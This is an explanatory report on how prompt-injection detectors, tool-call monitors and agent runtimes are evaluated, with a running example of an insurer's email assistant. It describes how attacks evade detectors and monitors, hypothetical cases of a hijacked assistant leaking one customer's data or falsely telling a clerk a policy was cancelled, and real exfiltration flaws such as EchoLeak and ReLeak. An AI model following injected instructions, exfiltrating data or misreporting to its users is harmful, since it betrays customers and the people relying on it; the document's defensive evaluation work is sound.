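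Metere also published the test program and the result for every sample, so readers can recompute the scores, and invites them to test other runtimes. Such detailed criticism of the test is possible only because the paper explains how it worked. An outside group could keep the program and replace the wider set of patterns with an independent check. Metere suggests an existing tool for finding leaked passwords and expects similar results. For F1, where an attack doesn't need to contain a password, human reviewers would probably be better.

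The paper concludes that enclawed is "fully safe" from the kinds of attack that F1 to F4 name, which is a stronger claim than its methods section supports. The first enclawed paper is a better guide to what these components can do. In it, Metere describes the scanner that produced the F3 and F4 scores as "a backstop, not a primary control", because it can't recognise anything outside its catalogue. Metere also doesn't promise a complete defence against prompt injection, which the F1 samples imitated.

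Metere has a commercial interest in the comparison. The test includes both the free, open-source version of enclawed and the proprietary version, which Metere's company distributes commercially. By October 2026, Metere was at Enclawed, Inc., which offers proprietary tools and a hardware device that works with enclawed. This interest is a reason to want an independent test, but it isn't evidence that the counts are wrong. The main weaknesses come from how Metere defined an attack, and they would be just as serious without the commercial interest.

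### The attacks outside the score

Even if Metere had tested all four categories as defined, they would cover only part of what can go wrong. The threat model in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* lists five exclusions and warns that a detection rate of 1.000 on F1 to F4 "does not imply 1.000 on these":

- read-only exfiltration, in which private data gets out without any change that would make $D$ differ from $S$
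- TOCTOU races, in which the state changes between the moment the runtime checks it and the moment it acts on it
- collusion by an operator who has full access
- side channels in which timing reveals information
- direct attacks on the cryptography.

Besides indirect injection through unchecked tool outputs, the paper leaves two problems to future work. One is detecting private data that the agent has paraphrased, which a scanner for fixed patterns won't recognise. The other is working out whether an action matches what the user meant.

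The later Metere paper adds F5, in which the action reaches the right target with the wrong content. The insurer would care a great deal about F5. If the assistant sends Ana a reply containing Ben's bank details and logs the reply correctly, then $D = S$.

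## Why does a detection rate on known attacks not carry over to related ones?

A detection rate estimates the chance that a detector will flag another attack from the same source as the test attacks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, treats test questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen pool. If a vendor tested the insurer's detector on emails generated from templates, the pool is every email those templates could produce. A thief who has never seen the templates will probably write an email outside that pool. The detection rate might still hold for such emails, but the test gives no evidence that it does.

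### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose a detector misses none of $n$ attacks. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, because rare misses may not have come up. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of miss rates that fit the result reasonably well. The best-known formula for it fails here, since it gives a range of zero width whenever the observed miss rate is zero, even after three tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) discusses this problem and describes alternatives, including the Wilson interval. Its upper limit is

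$$\frac{2n\hat p + z^2 + z\sqrt{z^2 + 4n\hat p(1-\hat p)}}{2(n + z^2)}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed miss rate and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If $\hat p = 0$, this simplifies to

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}$$

After 100 attacks without a miss, the true miss rate could be as high as 3.7%. That limit falls to 0.04% after 10,000 attacks and to about 0.01% for the 40,000 template attacks in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*.

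These limits apply only to the pool that the attacks came from. Suppose attacks fall into several kinds, where kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the pool and the detector flags a fraction $r_k$ of it. The detection rate is then

$$\sum_k w_k r_k$$

A kind of attack that is missing from the test has a share of zero, so the detector's performance on it can't affect the result. For example, the insurer's detector might flag every email that openly gives the assistant an order, but only a tenth of those that invent a refund policy. If the test contains only open orders, the score is 100%. If 30% of real attacks invent a policy and the rest give open orders, the detector catches 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 10%, or 73%. The 95% confidence interval is 96.3% to 100% for a test with 100 open orders, and 99.96% to 100% for one with 10,000. Neither includes 73%, and the larger test is more misleading because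 it makes the wrong rate look more certain.

Statisticians call this change in the mix a distribution shift. It can happen by accident, for example when the insurer starts selling to a new type of customer, but an adaptive attacker causes it deliberately by switching to attacks the detector misses.

The formula also assumes independent draws. Attacks from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so each adds less information than an independent attack would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular tests, which is like having about a ninth as many independent questions. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a similar correction widened the intervals by a median factor of 4.1.

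### Thousands of attacks, few strategies

A red team attacks a system on behalf of the people who run it. Developers now automate much of this work by having one model write attacks, then training their agent to resist the ones that succeed. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a more successful attack generator leads to a safer agent.

The researchers ran two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained each model on each collection in two ways, and tested three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks from a different benchmark. The table shows the result for whichever attack did best.

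| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct actions | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of correct actions | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

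PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. This is limited evidence, because three of the four differences were only one or two tasks. Against Llama, the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so only the Qwen results reveal much about the effect of size, and those results conflict. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

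There is stronger evidence that the generators repeat strategies. He, Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the attacks by strategy. The model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. RL-Hammer's grade levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's grade stagnated or fell after the first two of nine stages, although PISmith kept finding attacks that worked. Both generators have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, and a generator can reword one strategy indefinitely. When the researchers rewarded a generator for new strategies, it reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama, so there were more strategies to find. But both older collections levelled off, so repetition alone doesn't explain why PISmith's did worse on Qwen.

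The study is about training, but the same repetition would distort a test. If a detector flagged all 7,132 of PISmith's attacks, the Wilson upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.05%. But if those attacks were rewordings of 20 strategies, and the detector caught either every version of a strategy or none, the test would contain only 20 independent results and the limit would be 16%. A vendor that advertises thousands of blocked attacks should also say how many strategies they represent.

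### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

In October 2026, Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how much detectors' scores change from one benchmark to another. The study covered fifteen detectors that anyone can download, some after accepting a licence. It used three benchmarks:

- BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.
- AgentDojo simulates an agent that handles office work, banking, travel and Slack messages.
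- τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. It has no attacks of its own, so Liu added some from another collection, InjecAgent.

For the two agent benchmarks, Liu ran each task's correct tool calls with and without the attacks, and labelled a tool output as an attack if it differed between the two runs.

Each detector gives a text a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but also fewer attacks caught. Liu set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of benign texts, because a detector that screens every tool output will see far more benign ones than attacks. These are the detection rates for six of the detectors:

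| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

An insurer that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses almost every AgentDojo attack at this threshold. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73.1% of these attacks but also flags 20.0% of the benign outputs. It gives the maximum score to a message saying only that a password has been updated.

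Liu compared how the benchmarks ranked fifteen detectors, using a correlation that is 1 if two benchmarks put them in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For detection, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, which could easily be chance with so few detectors. For false alarms, it was 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. So the insurer could learn something useful about false alarms from another company's agent, but much less about detection.

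Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent benchmarks, but the confidence interval from its τ-bench results did not predict its miss rate on other benchmarks. It caught all 584 attacks in τ-bench, which gives a Wilson upper limit of 0.65% on its miss rate. Those 584 outputs reuse 62 attack instructions, and treating them as 62 independent results raises the limit to 5.8%. The same detector missed 17.8% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62.3% on BIPIA.

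### What the detectors had learned

According to Liu, detectors work on inputs that resemble their training data. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. None of the attacks behind its 95.1% score were among them, so memorisation alone does not explain the score. But those attacks came from the same source as the training attacks, and BIPIA had inserted them into the same types of document.

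PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool outputs. Having seen the wording did not appear to help PIGuard detect these attacks in τ-bench. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of the 53 and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine, although nine attacks is a small group for comparison.

Liu searched the relevant parts of Horizon-Labs's training data and found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks. The search could find only exact copies, so the data may include paraphrases. Horizon-Labs's developers had also trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, which the agent benchmarks also contain.

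Changing the attack wording within one benchmark also had little effect on detection rates. When Liu replaced AgentDojo's three attack templates with five others, no detector's rate changed by more than about ten percentage points. But Prismor's rate fell by 57 points from AgentDojo to τ-bench.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on two detectors, because the developers of the others don't publish enough to check it. Prompt Guard 2 doesn't fit it neatly. Its documentation mentions no training on agent data, yet it caught more than half of the attacks in both agent benchmarks. Liu suggests that AgentDojo's attacks resemble ordinary direct injections, which could partly explain the result. But "resemblance" is vague, so it is easier to apply after seeing the results than before.

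In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found a similar problem with detectors that read a model's internal activity. The usual test trains a detector on part of each dataset and tests it on the rest. Fomin instead used 18 datasets of attacks and benign text, holding out one whole dataset at a time for testing. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random benign item, and guessing gives 0.5. For detectors built on one model, the AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across four models, the usual test overstated the AUC by 0.080 to 0.165.

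A detector can do well in the usual test by recognising which dataset a text came from, because many of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign text. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. However, removing the 14 most obvious of these shortcuts from a detector barely changed its AUC, and Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

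A detector's score also depends on whether the test attacks worked. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, gave 2,000 attacks to a Qwen model and compared detection methods on the 800 that succeeded and the 1,200 that failed. Two methods, PIShield and Attention Tracker, had almost the same AUC overall, at 0.793 and 0.794. On successful attacks, PIShield scored 0.637 and Attention Tracker 0.949. On failed attacks, PIShield scored 0.898 and Attention Tracker 0.691. The insurer loses records only when an attack succeeds, so testing mostly on failed attacks could lead the insurer to choose the worse detector.

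### Detectors that read the record of tool calls

A hijacked agent has to act through its tools, so some detectors ignore incoming text and look for signs of an attack in the record of a finished session. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested whether such detectors transfer any better than those that read incoming text. They trained five on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial sessions, and tested them on recorded AgentDojo sessions. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the AgentDojo attacks were detectable.

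One of the five detectors scored each session only by weighting the words that appeared in it. Its AUC was 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo, but 0.520 when trained on one benchmark and tested on the other. AgentDrift used different templates for different types of session, and the token "2026" appeared in 74.2% of benign training sessions but only 4.6% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in no benign one. A detector could therefore do very well on either benchmark without learning how a hijacked agent behaves.

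The other detectors relied partly on a cue that the attacker controls. When Abbasi and colleagues changed that cue in the attacked AgentDrift sessions, one detector's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They didn't check whether the altered attacks would still work on an agent.

One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It uses a language model to check whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. It had not been trained on either benchmark, and it reached an AUC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. This suggests that the problem is training on a single benchmark, though Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo and may have adjusted it to improve the result.

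Abbasi and colleagues also hid the names of the tools at test time, to imitate an agent that has been given new ones. Three detectors ended up in reverse order:

| What the detector reads | AUC, all tools familiar | AUC, no tools familiar | False-positive rate, all familiar | False-positive rate, none familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as session length | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
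| Behaviour and which tools the agent used | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Behaviour and the order of the tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The detector that was best on familiar tools became the worst when roughly half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools, which could happen if the insurer replaced its claims software. This happened because the third detector represents every unfamiliar tool by one "unknown" symbol, which had never come up in training, so its response to that symbol was arbitrary. Hiding a fifth of the tool names during training kept the false-positive rate at 7% or below, although the AUC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794. In a related test on AgentDojo, the first two detectors didn't consistently change places, so the reversal may be less common outside artificial data.

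Detectors can also do worse on tasks they weren't trained on. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026), a detector's AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.640 when the test used only tasks absent from training. Tasks in that data used different tools, so a detector could identify the task from its tools. Abbasi and colleagues saw no clear drop on unfamiliar tasks, probably because all the tasks in each area of AgentDrift share the same tools.

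### Precision when attacks are rare

Even if a detection rate carried over perfectly, it wouldn't tell the insurer how many alerts are real. That share is called precision, and it depends on how common attacks are. Let $\pi$ be the share of sessions that are attacks, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate. Out of $N$ sessions, the detector correctly flags $\pi r N$ attacks and wrongly flags $(1-\pi) f N$ benign sessions. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts cancels $N$:

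$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The second detector in the table had a recall of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2% on familiar tools. Suppose it is run on the records of 1,000 sessions, 2% of which are attacks. It flags about 15 of the 20 attacks and 188 of the 980 benign sessions. Its precision is about 0.076, so an analyst would check about twelve false alarms for every real attack flagged. If half the sessions were attacks, as in many test sets, the same detector would have a precision of 0.80.

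For half of its alerts to be real attacks at a 2% attack rate, this detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1.6% with the same recall. Even a 1% false-positive rate can be too high if attacks are rarer. If one tool output in a thousand were an attack, only 7.6% of the alerts from a detector with Horizon-Labs' AgentDojo results (82.2% recall at 1% false positives) would be real.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects intruders on computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in the software's performance. Agent benchmarks still tend not to show the problem. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

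Precision also depends on the type of benign session. AgentDrift includes benign sessions that are deliberately hard to classify, and the detector in the example flagged 38.7% of these but only 11.8% of ordinary ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if every benign session were ordinary and 0.039 if every one were hard. AlignmentCheck transferred well, but at the same attack rate its precision on AgentDojo would be 0.096 with an open model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, its precision would be 0.320 on AgentDojo but 0.054 on AgentDrift.

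### Could a good enough filter catch everything?

More varied training data might fix some of these failures. Two theoretical papers argue that a filter (a detector that blocks what it flags) can never be perfect, but both rely on assumptions that may not hold for a given system.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a provider that forbids text based on its meaning. They first show that when the text can contain programs, no filter can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable, because no procedure can. They acknowledge that this doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but note that malware has proved difficult to detect in practice.

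Glukhov and colleagues' second result covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its output reversibly when told to, that the recipient may be able to decode it when the filter can't, and that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden. Under these assumptions, the filter must allow everything or block everything. They acknowledge that models may not follow encoding instructions reliably, although a model with a tool for running code might. They don't prove an equivalent result for filters on a model's input. They recommend treating this as a security problem, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

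*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some models, no filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. This result assumes that a certain kind of cryptographic puzzle exists, that there is a varied supply of innocent prompts, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't inspect the model's internals when in use. A second theorem says that for some models and some standards of harm, no efficient filter can recognise harmful outputs, even if it has more computing time than the model.

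Both theorems show that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct for prompt filters may behave in a contrived way. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. This goes further than the theorems, which don't show that the insurer's model is one of the bad cases or how often a filter would fail on it. The theorems do rule out a general promise that an outside filter will work for any model and any prompt. A vendor that makes this promise needs an argument about the particular model, which a high detection rate doesn't provide.

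### What to report with a detection rate

Abbasi and colleagues end with seven recommendations for evaluating detectors that read tool-call records, and most of them apply to other detectors too. Combined with Liu's advice and the statistics above, they suggest that a report should include:

- **The pool and its size.** The report should name the source of the attacks, how many there were, how many distinct strategies they used, and a confidence interval that allows for related attacks.
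- **The threshold.** The evaluators should fix it without using test data and report recall and the false-positive rate together. Liu set thresholds on the same benign texts used for testing, which favours the detectors, as the paper acknowledges.
- **Precision at realistic attack rates.** Abbasi and colleagues suggest rates such as 1% to 10%. The insurer could add its own estimate.
- **Results by type.** This means a false-positive rate for each type of benign item and a recall for each type of attack, along with how the evaluators labelled attacks that failed.
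- **Familiar and unfamiliar tools.** The report should give the share of test tool calls whose tools appeared in training, and include a test in which many of the tools are new.
- **A second benchmark.** If a detector fails there, the evaluators should also train the same design on the second benchmark, to find out whether its attacks are detectable at all.
- **A crude baseline.** If a detector that only weighs words scores just as well, the benchmark is probably too easy. Evaluators should also alter any cue that an attacker controls and test again.
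- **The training data.** Readers need to know whether it includes the benchmark or anything generated in the same way.
- **The cost of false alarms.** Liu counts the share of tasks that a detector would stop by flagging at least one benign output. For PIGuard on AgentDojo, a false-positive rate of 29.5% per output would stop 59.8% of tasks.

An operator can do part of this without the vendor. The insurer already has thousands of benign tool outputs from its own assistant, so it could run a detector over them to measure the false-positive rate that matters to it. Real attacks are harder to collect, so it will usually have to rely on a recall figure from someone else's test.

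The seven recommendations don't include a test against an attacker who adapts to the detector, and only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed included one. Anyone who reports a detection rate from a test whose attacks were fixed in advance should say so next to the rate.

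## Which leaks and harms pass a check that compares actions with records?

Suppose Ana, the customer who asks when her policy renews, wants to steal Ben's bank details. Her email contains hidden instructions, which the assistant follows. The insurer compares $D$, the changes the assistant made, with $S$, the changes logged as successful.

| What happens | Count in $D$ | Count in $S$ |
|---|---|---|
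| The assistant emails Ana her own renewal date, as it should | Ana: 1 | Ana: 1 |
| The assistant emails Ana Ben's bank details | Ana: 1 | Ana: 1 |
| The assistant opens Ben's record, and his details leave in a request for a web page | None | None |
| The assistant tells the clerk, falsely, that Ben has cancelled his policy | None | None |

The counts match in every row, so the check passes all four.

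In the third row, reading Ben's record doesn't change it, so $D$ gains no entry. $S$ doesn't gain one either, because *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* builds $S$ only from log entries for irreversible operations. The full log may still contain the lookup, and an investigator who already suspected a leak could find it there. The assistant then sends the details out in the address of a page it requests. Whether $D$ includes that request depends on how the insurer measures $D$. Comparing files before and after wouldn't reveal it.

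The insurer could add reads to the comparison by checking the runtime's log against the database's own list of lookups. This would expose any lookup the runtime failed to record. But here the assistant used its normal tool with the clerk's permission, so the two lists would match.

The second row passes because each entry contains only an action type and a target. Adding a fingerprint of the message body would help catch changes made to the reply after the runtime approved it. But if the model wrote Ben's details into the reply from the start, the check would still pass, because the approved and delivered messages would have the same fingerprint.

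### What a content scanner recognises

A content scanner reads the message itself, so it might stop the reply in the second row. The scanner in enclawed, as Metere describes it, looks for access keys for cloud services, secrecy markings such as classification banners, and personal data in standard formats, including card numbers, phone numbers, email addresses and international bank account numbers (IBANs). If the reply to Ana contains Ben's IBAN, the scanner should find it.

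It would find Ana's own IBAN just as easily, because the pattern describes an IBAN's format, not its owner. In Metere's tests, a message was blocked if it contained both an email address and an international phone number, and many companies put both in their email signatures. An insurer's emails contain such formats on purpose, so the insurer would probably have to loosen the rules or accept a lot of blocked replies. Metere argues that these formats don't appear in routine chat by accident, which may be true, but that argument doesn't cover the insurer's emails.

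The scanner also misses a lot. The formats Metere lists don't include Ben's home address or renewal date, and the assistant could describe his finances in an ordinary sentence. Metere says the scanner can't detect paraphrased data or text that exists only in an image. The insurer could catch more than general patterns do by searching each reply for exact values from other customers' records. That search would find Ben's street name in a letter to Ana, but not a description such as "he lives two doors down from the station".

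Tests for leaks have the same weakness. Alpay and Alpay plant a marked secret and count a leak if the exact mark appears in the agent's response. A match proves that the agent leaked the secret. The absence of a match doesn't prove that it kept the secret, because the agent may have paraphrased it or revealed something closely related. Their broader definition of leakage is the mutual information between the secret and the response, which with the instructions and policy held fixed is

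$$I(X; Y \mid L)$$

where $X$ is the secret, $Y$ is the response and $L$ is whatever the policy allows the recipient to learn. This is zero only if the response reveals nothing about the secret beyond $L$. Suppose Ana thinks it equally likely that Ben is or isn't a customer, and the assistant truthfully tells her that he is. She has learned one bit, and the reply contains no string that a scanner could have looked for. The definition covers the paraphrases that exact matching misses, but it is much harder to measure, since it depends on the probabilities of all the responses the agent might have given.

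### Tracking where the information came from

To stop a paraphrased leak, the runtime would have to track where information came from, regardless of its wording. It would label each piece of data on arrival, pass the labels on to anything the model wrote after reading that data, and check them before sending anything out.

enclawed has rules for comparing such labels, which Metere takes from Bell-LaPadula, a model of military secrecy from the 1970s. If all customer data is equally secret, the rule for sending a message reduces to

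$$C_{\text{context}} \subseteq C_{\text{recipient}}$$

where $C_{\text{context}}$ is the set of customers whose data the model has read and $C_{\text{recipient}}$ is the set whose data the recipient may see. Once the model has read Ben's record, the first set is {Ana, Ben}. The second is {Ana}, so the runtime refuses to send the reply, even if it only hints at Ben's finances.

The runtime would also refuse to send Ana her own renewal date in that session, because it can't tell which record the model used. Narisetty and colleagues point out that software that sees only the tools' inputs and outputs can't observe how the model turned one text into another. To be safe, it has to assume that anything the model has read may have influenced whatever it writes next. The longer a session lasts, the fewer people the assistant can write to, unless someone with authority removes a label.

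Data also has to be labeled correctly when it arrives, and Narisetty and colleagues find that every system they surveyed under-specifies this step. One design, FIDES, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. enclawed can compare labels but doesn't yet track information through the model.

### EchoLeak and its successors

Researchers have found leaks of this kind in widely used products. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security firm's research team, told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot that they named EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that the attacker only had to send an employee an email, and the employee didn't have to open it. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering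 an ordinary question, it could follow the attacker's instructions and leak anything in its context, including the chat history and any company documents it had fetched.

Microsoft had several safeguards against this. Its detector for injected instructions missed the email, and a filter that should have removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed some of them. The web page could contact only permitted sites, but these included a Microsoft service that would pass the data on. Ravia adds that, as far as Aim Labs knew, a customer's administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack.

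A comparison of $D$ with $S$ would have found nothing wrong, because Copilot had only read documents it was allowed to read and answered a question. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, reports that the data left when the employee's own software displayed the answer and automatically sent a request. A log of Copilot's tool calls might not have included that request. In ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's research agent connected to Gmail, the request came from the provider's servers. The theft could therefore be invisible to a company that monitored its own computers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The researchers who found ShadowLeak reported that it worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

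Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished its patch for EchoLeak in May 2025. The fix was on Microsoft's side, so customers didn't have to do anything, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers had been affected.

The same research team, now part of Cato Networks, found three new ways to steal data from Copilot by email, again without a click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described them in December 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the attacks could reach work emails, chats and files, and that a documented block on outgoing traffic from Copilot's sandbox failed. Microsoft patched the three flaws on September 17, November 11 and November 15. Cato knew of no real attacks that used them.

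Another security firm, Varonis, found a leak in Copilot's search function that needed one click on a link. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists emails, meeting details, company files and one-time login codes among the data at risk. The link led to a real Microsoft address, so filters for suspicious links were unlikely to flag it (The Hacker News, *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails*, 2026). Microsoft has since mitigated the flaw, which it scored 6.5 out of 10 for severity, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak. The US National Vulnerability Database gave both 7.5, so the scores are a poor guide to which leak was worse.

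Researchers found all of these flaws, and the reports don't show how often criminals steal data this way. "No known exploitation" is weaker evidence here than for most attacks, because the victim may see only a normal answer to a normal question. Microsoft is better placed than its customers to know whether data was stolen, because it runs the servers.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as a case of the "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Similar attacks had already turned up in a dozen products. An assistant that reads the company's mail and can contact the outside world has all three, as does the insurer's assistant.

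Stealing data through an injection requires all three at once, so this kind of theft fails if any one is missing, even if the insurer's detector catches nothing. The assistant may still read Ana's email and obey it, but it has nothing to steal or nowhere to send it. Rewording the email might get Ana past a detector that catches 99% of known attacks, but it doesn't help her here.

Private data is probably the easiest element for the insurer to limit. Ordinary code could identify the sender and load only that customer's record before the model runs. Alpay and Alpay distinguish this from adding a warning to the prompt, which leaves the secret where the model can read it. If Ben's details never enter the context, the model can reveal them only by guessing. This works only if the insurer identifies senders correctly and the assistant has no other tool that can open Ben's record.

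Keeping out untrusted text is harder. The clerk could compare two households' policies in a session without access to email, but their records would still contain some fields that customers fill in themselves.

The strict version of enclawed removes the third element. It must never send anything to the public internet, and it uses only models that run on the organisation's own equipment. An assistant that answers customers' emails can't work under that rule, but the insurer could limit what the assistant can send. For example, the model could choose one of 16 standard letters, and ordinary code could fill in the renewal date from Ana's record. Because the model would write none of the text, its choice of letter could convey at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, far too little for a bank account number. The assistant would be less useful, since it couldn't answer a question that none of the letters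 covered.

An element that only seems to be missing gives no protection. Microsoft had restricted where data could go before both EchoLeak and ReLeak, but data could still get out in both cases. A list of approved sites controls where a request goes first, but not where the approved site forwards it. The insurer would have to check again for ways data could leave whenever it added a tool or its supplier added a feature.

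Some tasks also require the agent to act on untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of reading an email and adding the meeting it proposes to a calendar. The usual safeguard is to ask the user to approve the action, but the attacker can deceive the user, and people who receive many such requests tend to stop reading them.

### False summaries and other harm through text

Removing the exit doesn't stop a hijacked assistant from misleading the person who uses it. In the last row of the table, the assistant tells the clerk that Ben has cancelled his policy. If the clerk believes this and closes Ben's account by hand, Ben loses his cover. The assistant has changed nothing, and the clerk had permission to close the account.

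Narisetty and colleagues note that defences which check actions do not stop a misleading summary or an instruction aimed at the user. CaMeL, which builds its plan from the user's request, explicitly excludes such attacks from its scope. An agent can produce a false summary without any tool call beyond the reading that the clerk asked for, and a reference monitor's policy has no rule about whether a summary is true. To check that, the monitor would have to compare the meaning of the summary with that of the source, which would probably require a second language model that an attacker could also try to manipulate.

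The exclusion is reasonable for the designers because it lets them make a firm claim about actions. It matters more to the insurer, whose clerks may act on the assistant's answers dozens of times a day. Narisetty and colleagues expect the problem to grow as agents write more of the text that people rely on.

Tests that count unauthorised actions can't show how often such attacks work. When Narisetty and colleagues tested a small model on office tasks, no attack succeeded, even without a defence. In one case, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments, and a calendar entry contained instructions to forward a security code and delete an email. The model ignored the instructions and correctly described the three appointments. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that small agents tend to resist injections when the task is only to read and report.

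This is mildly encouraging, but the attacks in that test were designed to cause actions, and only actions counted as success. If an injection had merely made the model report two appointments instead of three, the test would have recorded a failed attack. A separate score for completing the user's task might have reflected the error. The undefended model completed only 56.3% of the office tasks under attack, but that score doesn't distinguish the attacks' effects from the model's ordinary mistakes.

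Alpay and Alpay come closer to testing this harm. In one of their tests, the agent summarises a document that contains an attacker's instruction, and the attack succeeds if a particular marker appears in the summary. The marker is easy to search for and reliably shows that the attacker influenced the text. A false statement about Ben's policy is harder to detect because it looks like any other sentence. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their test misses harm without a marker.

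Restricting the agent's tool calls barely reduced the success rate of the refund attacks by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues. This is some indirect evidence about false summaries, which are likely to be at least as hard to stop that way because there is no payment to inspect.

The insurer can catch some false statements by comparing them with a source that the attacker can't edit. For example, the clerk's screen could show the status of Ben's policy directly from the database, next to the assistant's summary. This wouldn't work for a summary of a long complaint, where the customer's letter is the only source, so the clerk would have to read the letter before doing anything serious. A list of the documents behind each answer would help the clerk decide what to read. The runtime, rather than the assistant, should produce that list, because in EchoLeak the attacker could get Copilot to leave the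 malicious email out of its references.

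## How do changes between check and action, and leaks through timing, limit a guarantee?

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to renew Ana's insurance if the premium is at most $600. The assistant looks up the premium, reads $500 and decides to go ahead. While the model is working, a routine update raises the premium to $700, and the assistant renews at the new price. Nobody attacked anything, the runtime's rules allowed the renewal, and the log matches what happened, but the renewal still broke the clerk's limit because the premium changed after the assistant checked it.

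A runtime has a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw if what it checks can change before it acts. Metere's threat model for enclawed excludes both these races and leaks through timing, so enclawed's perfect score covers neither.

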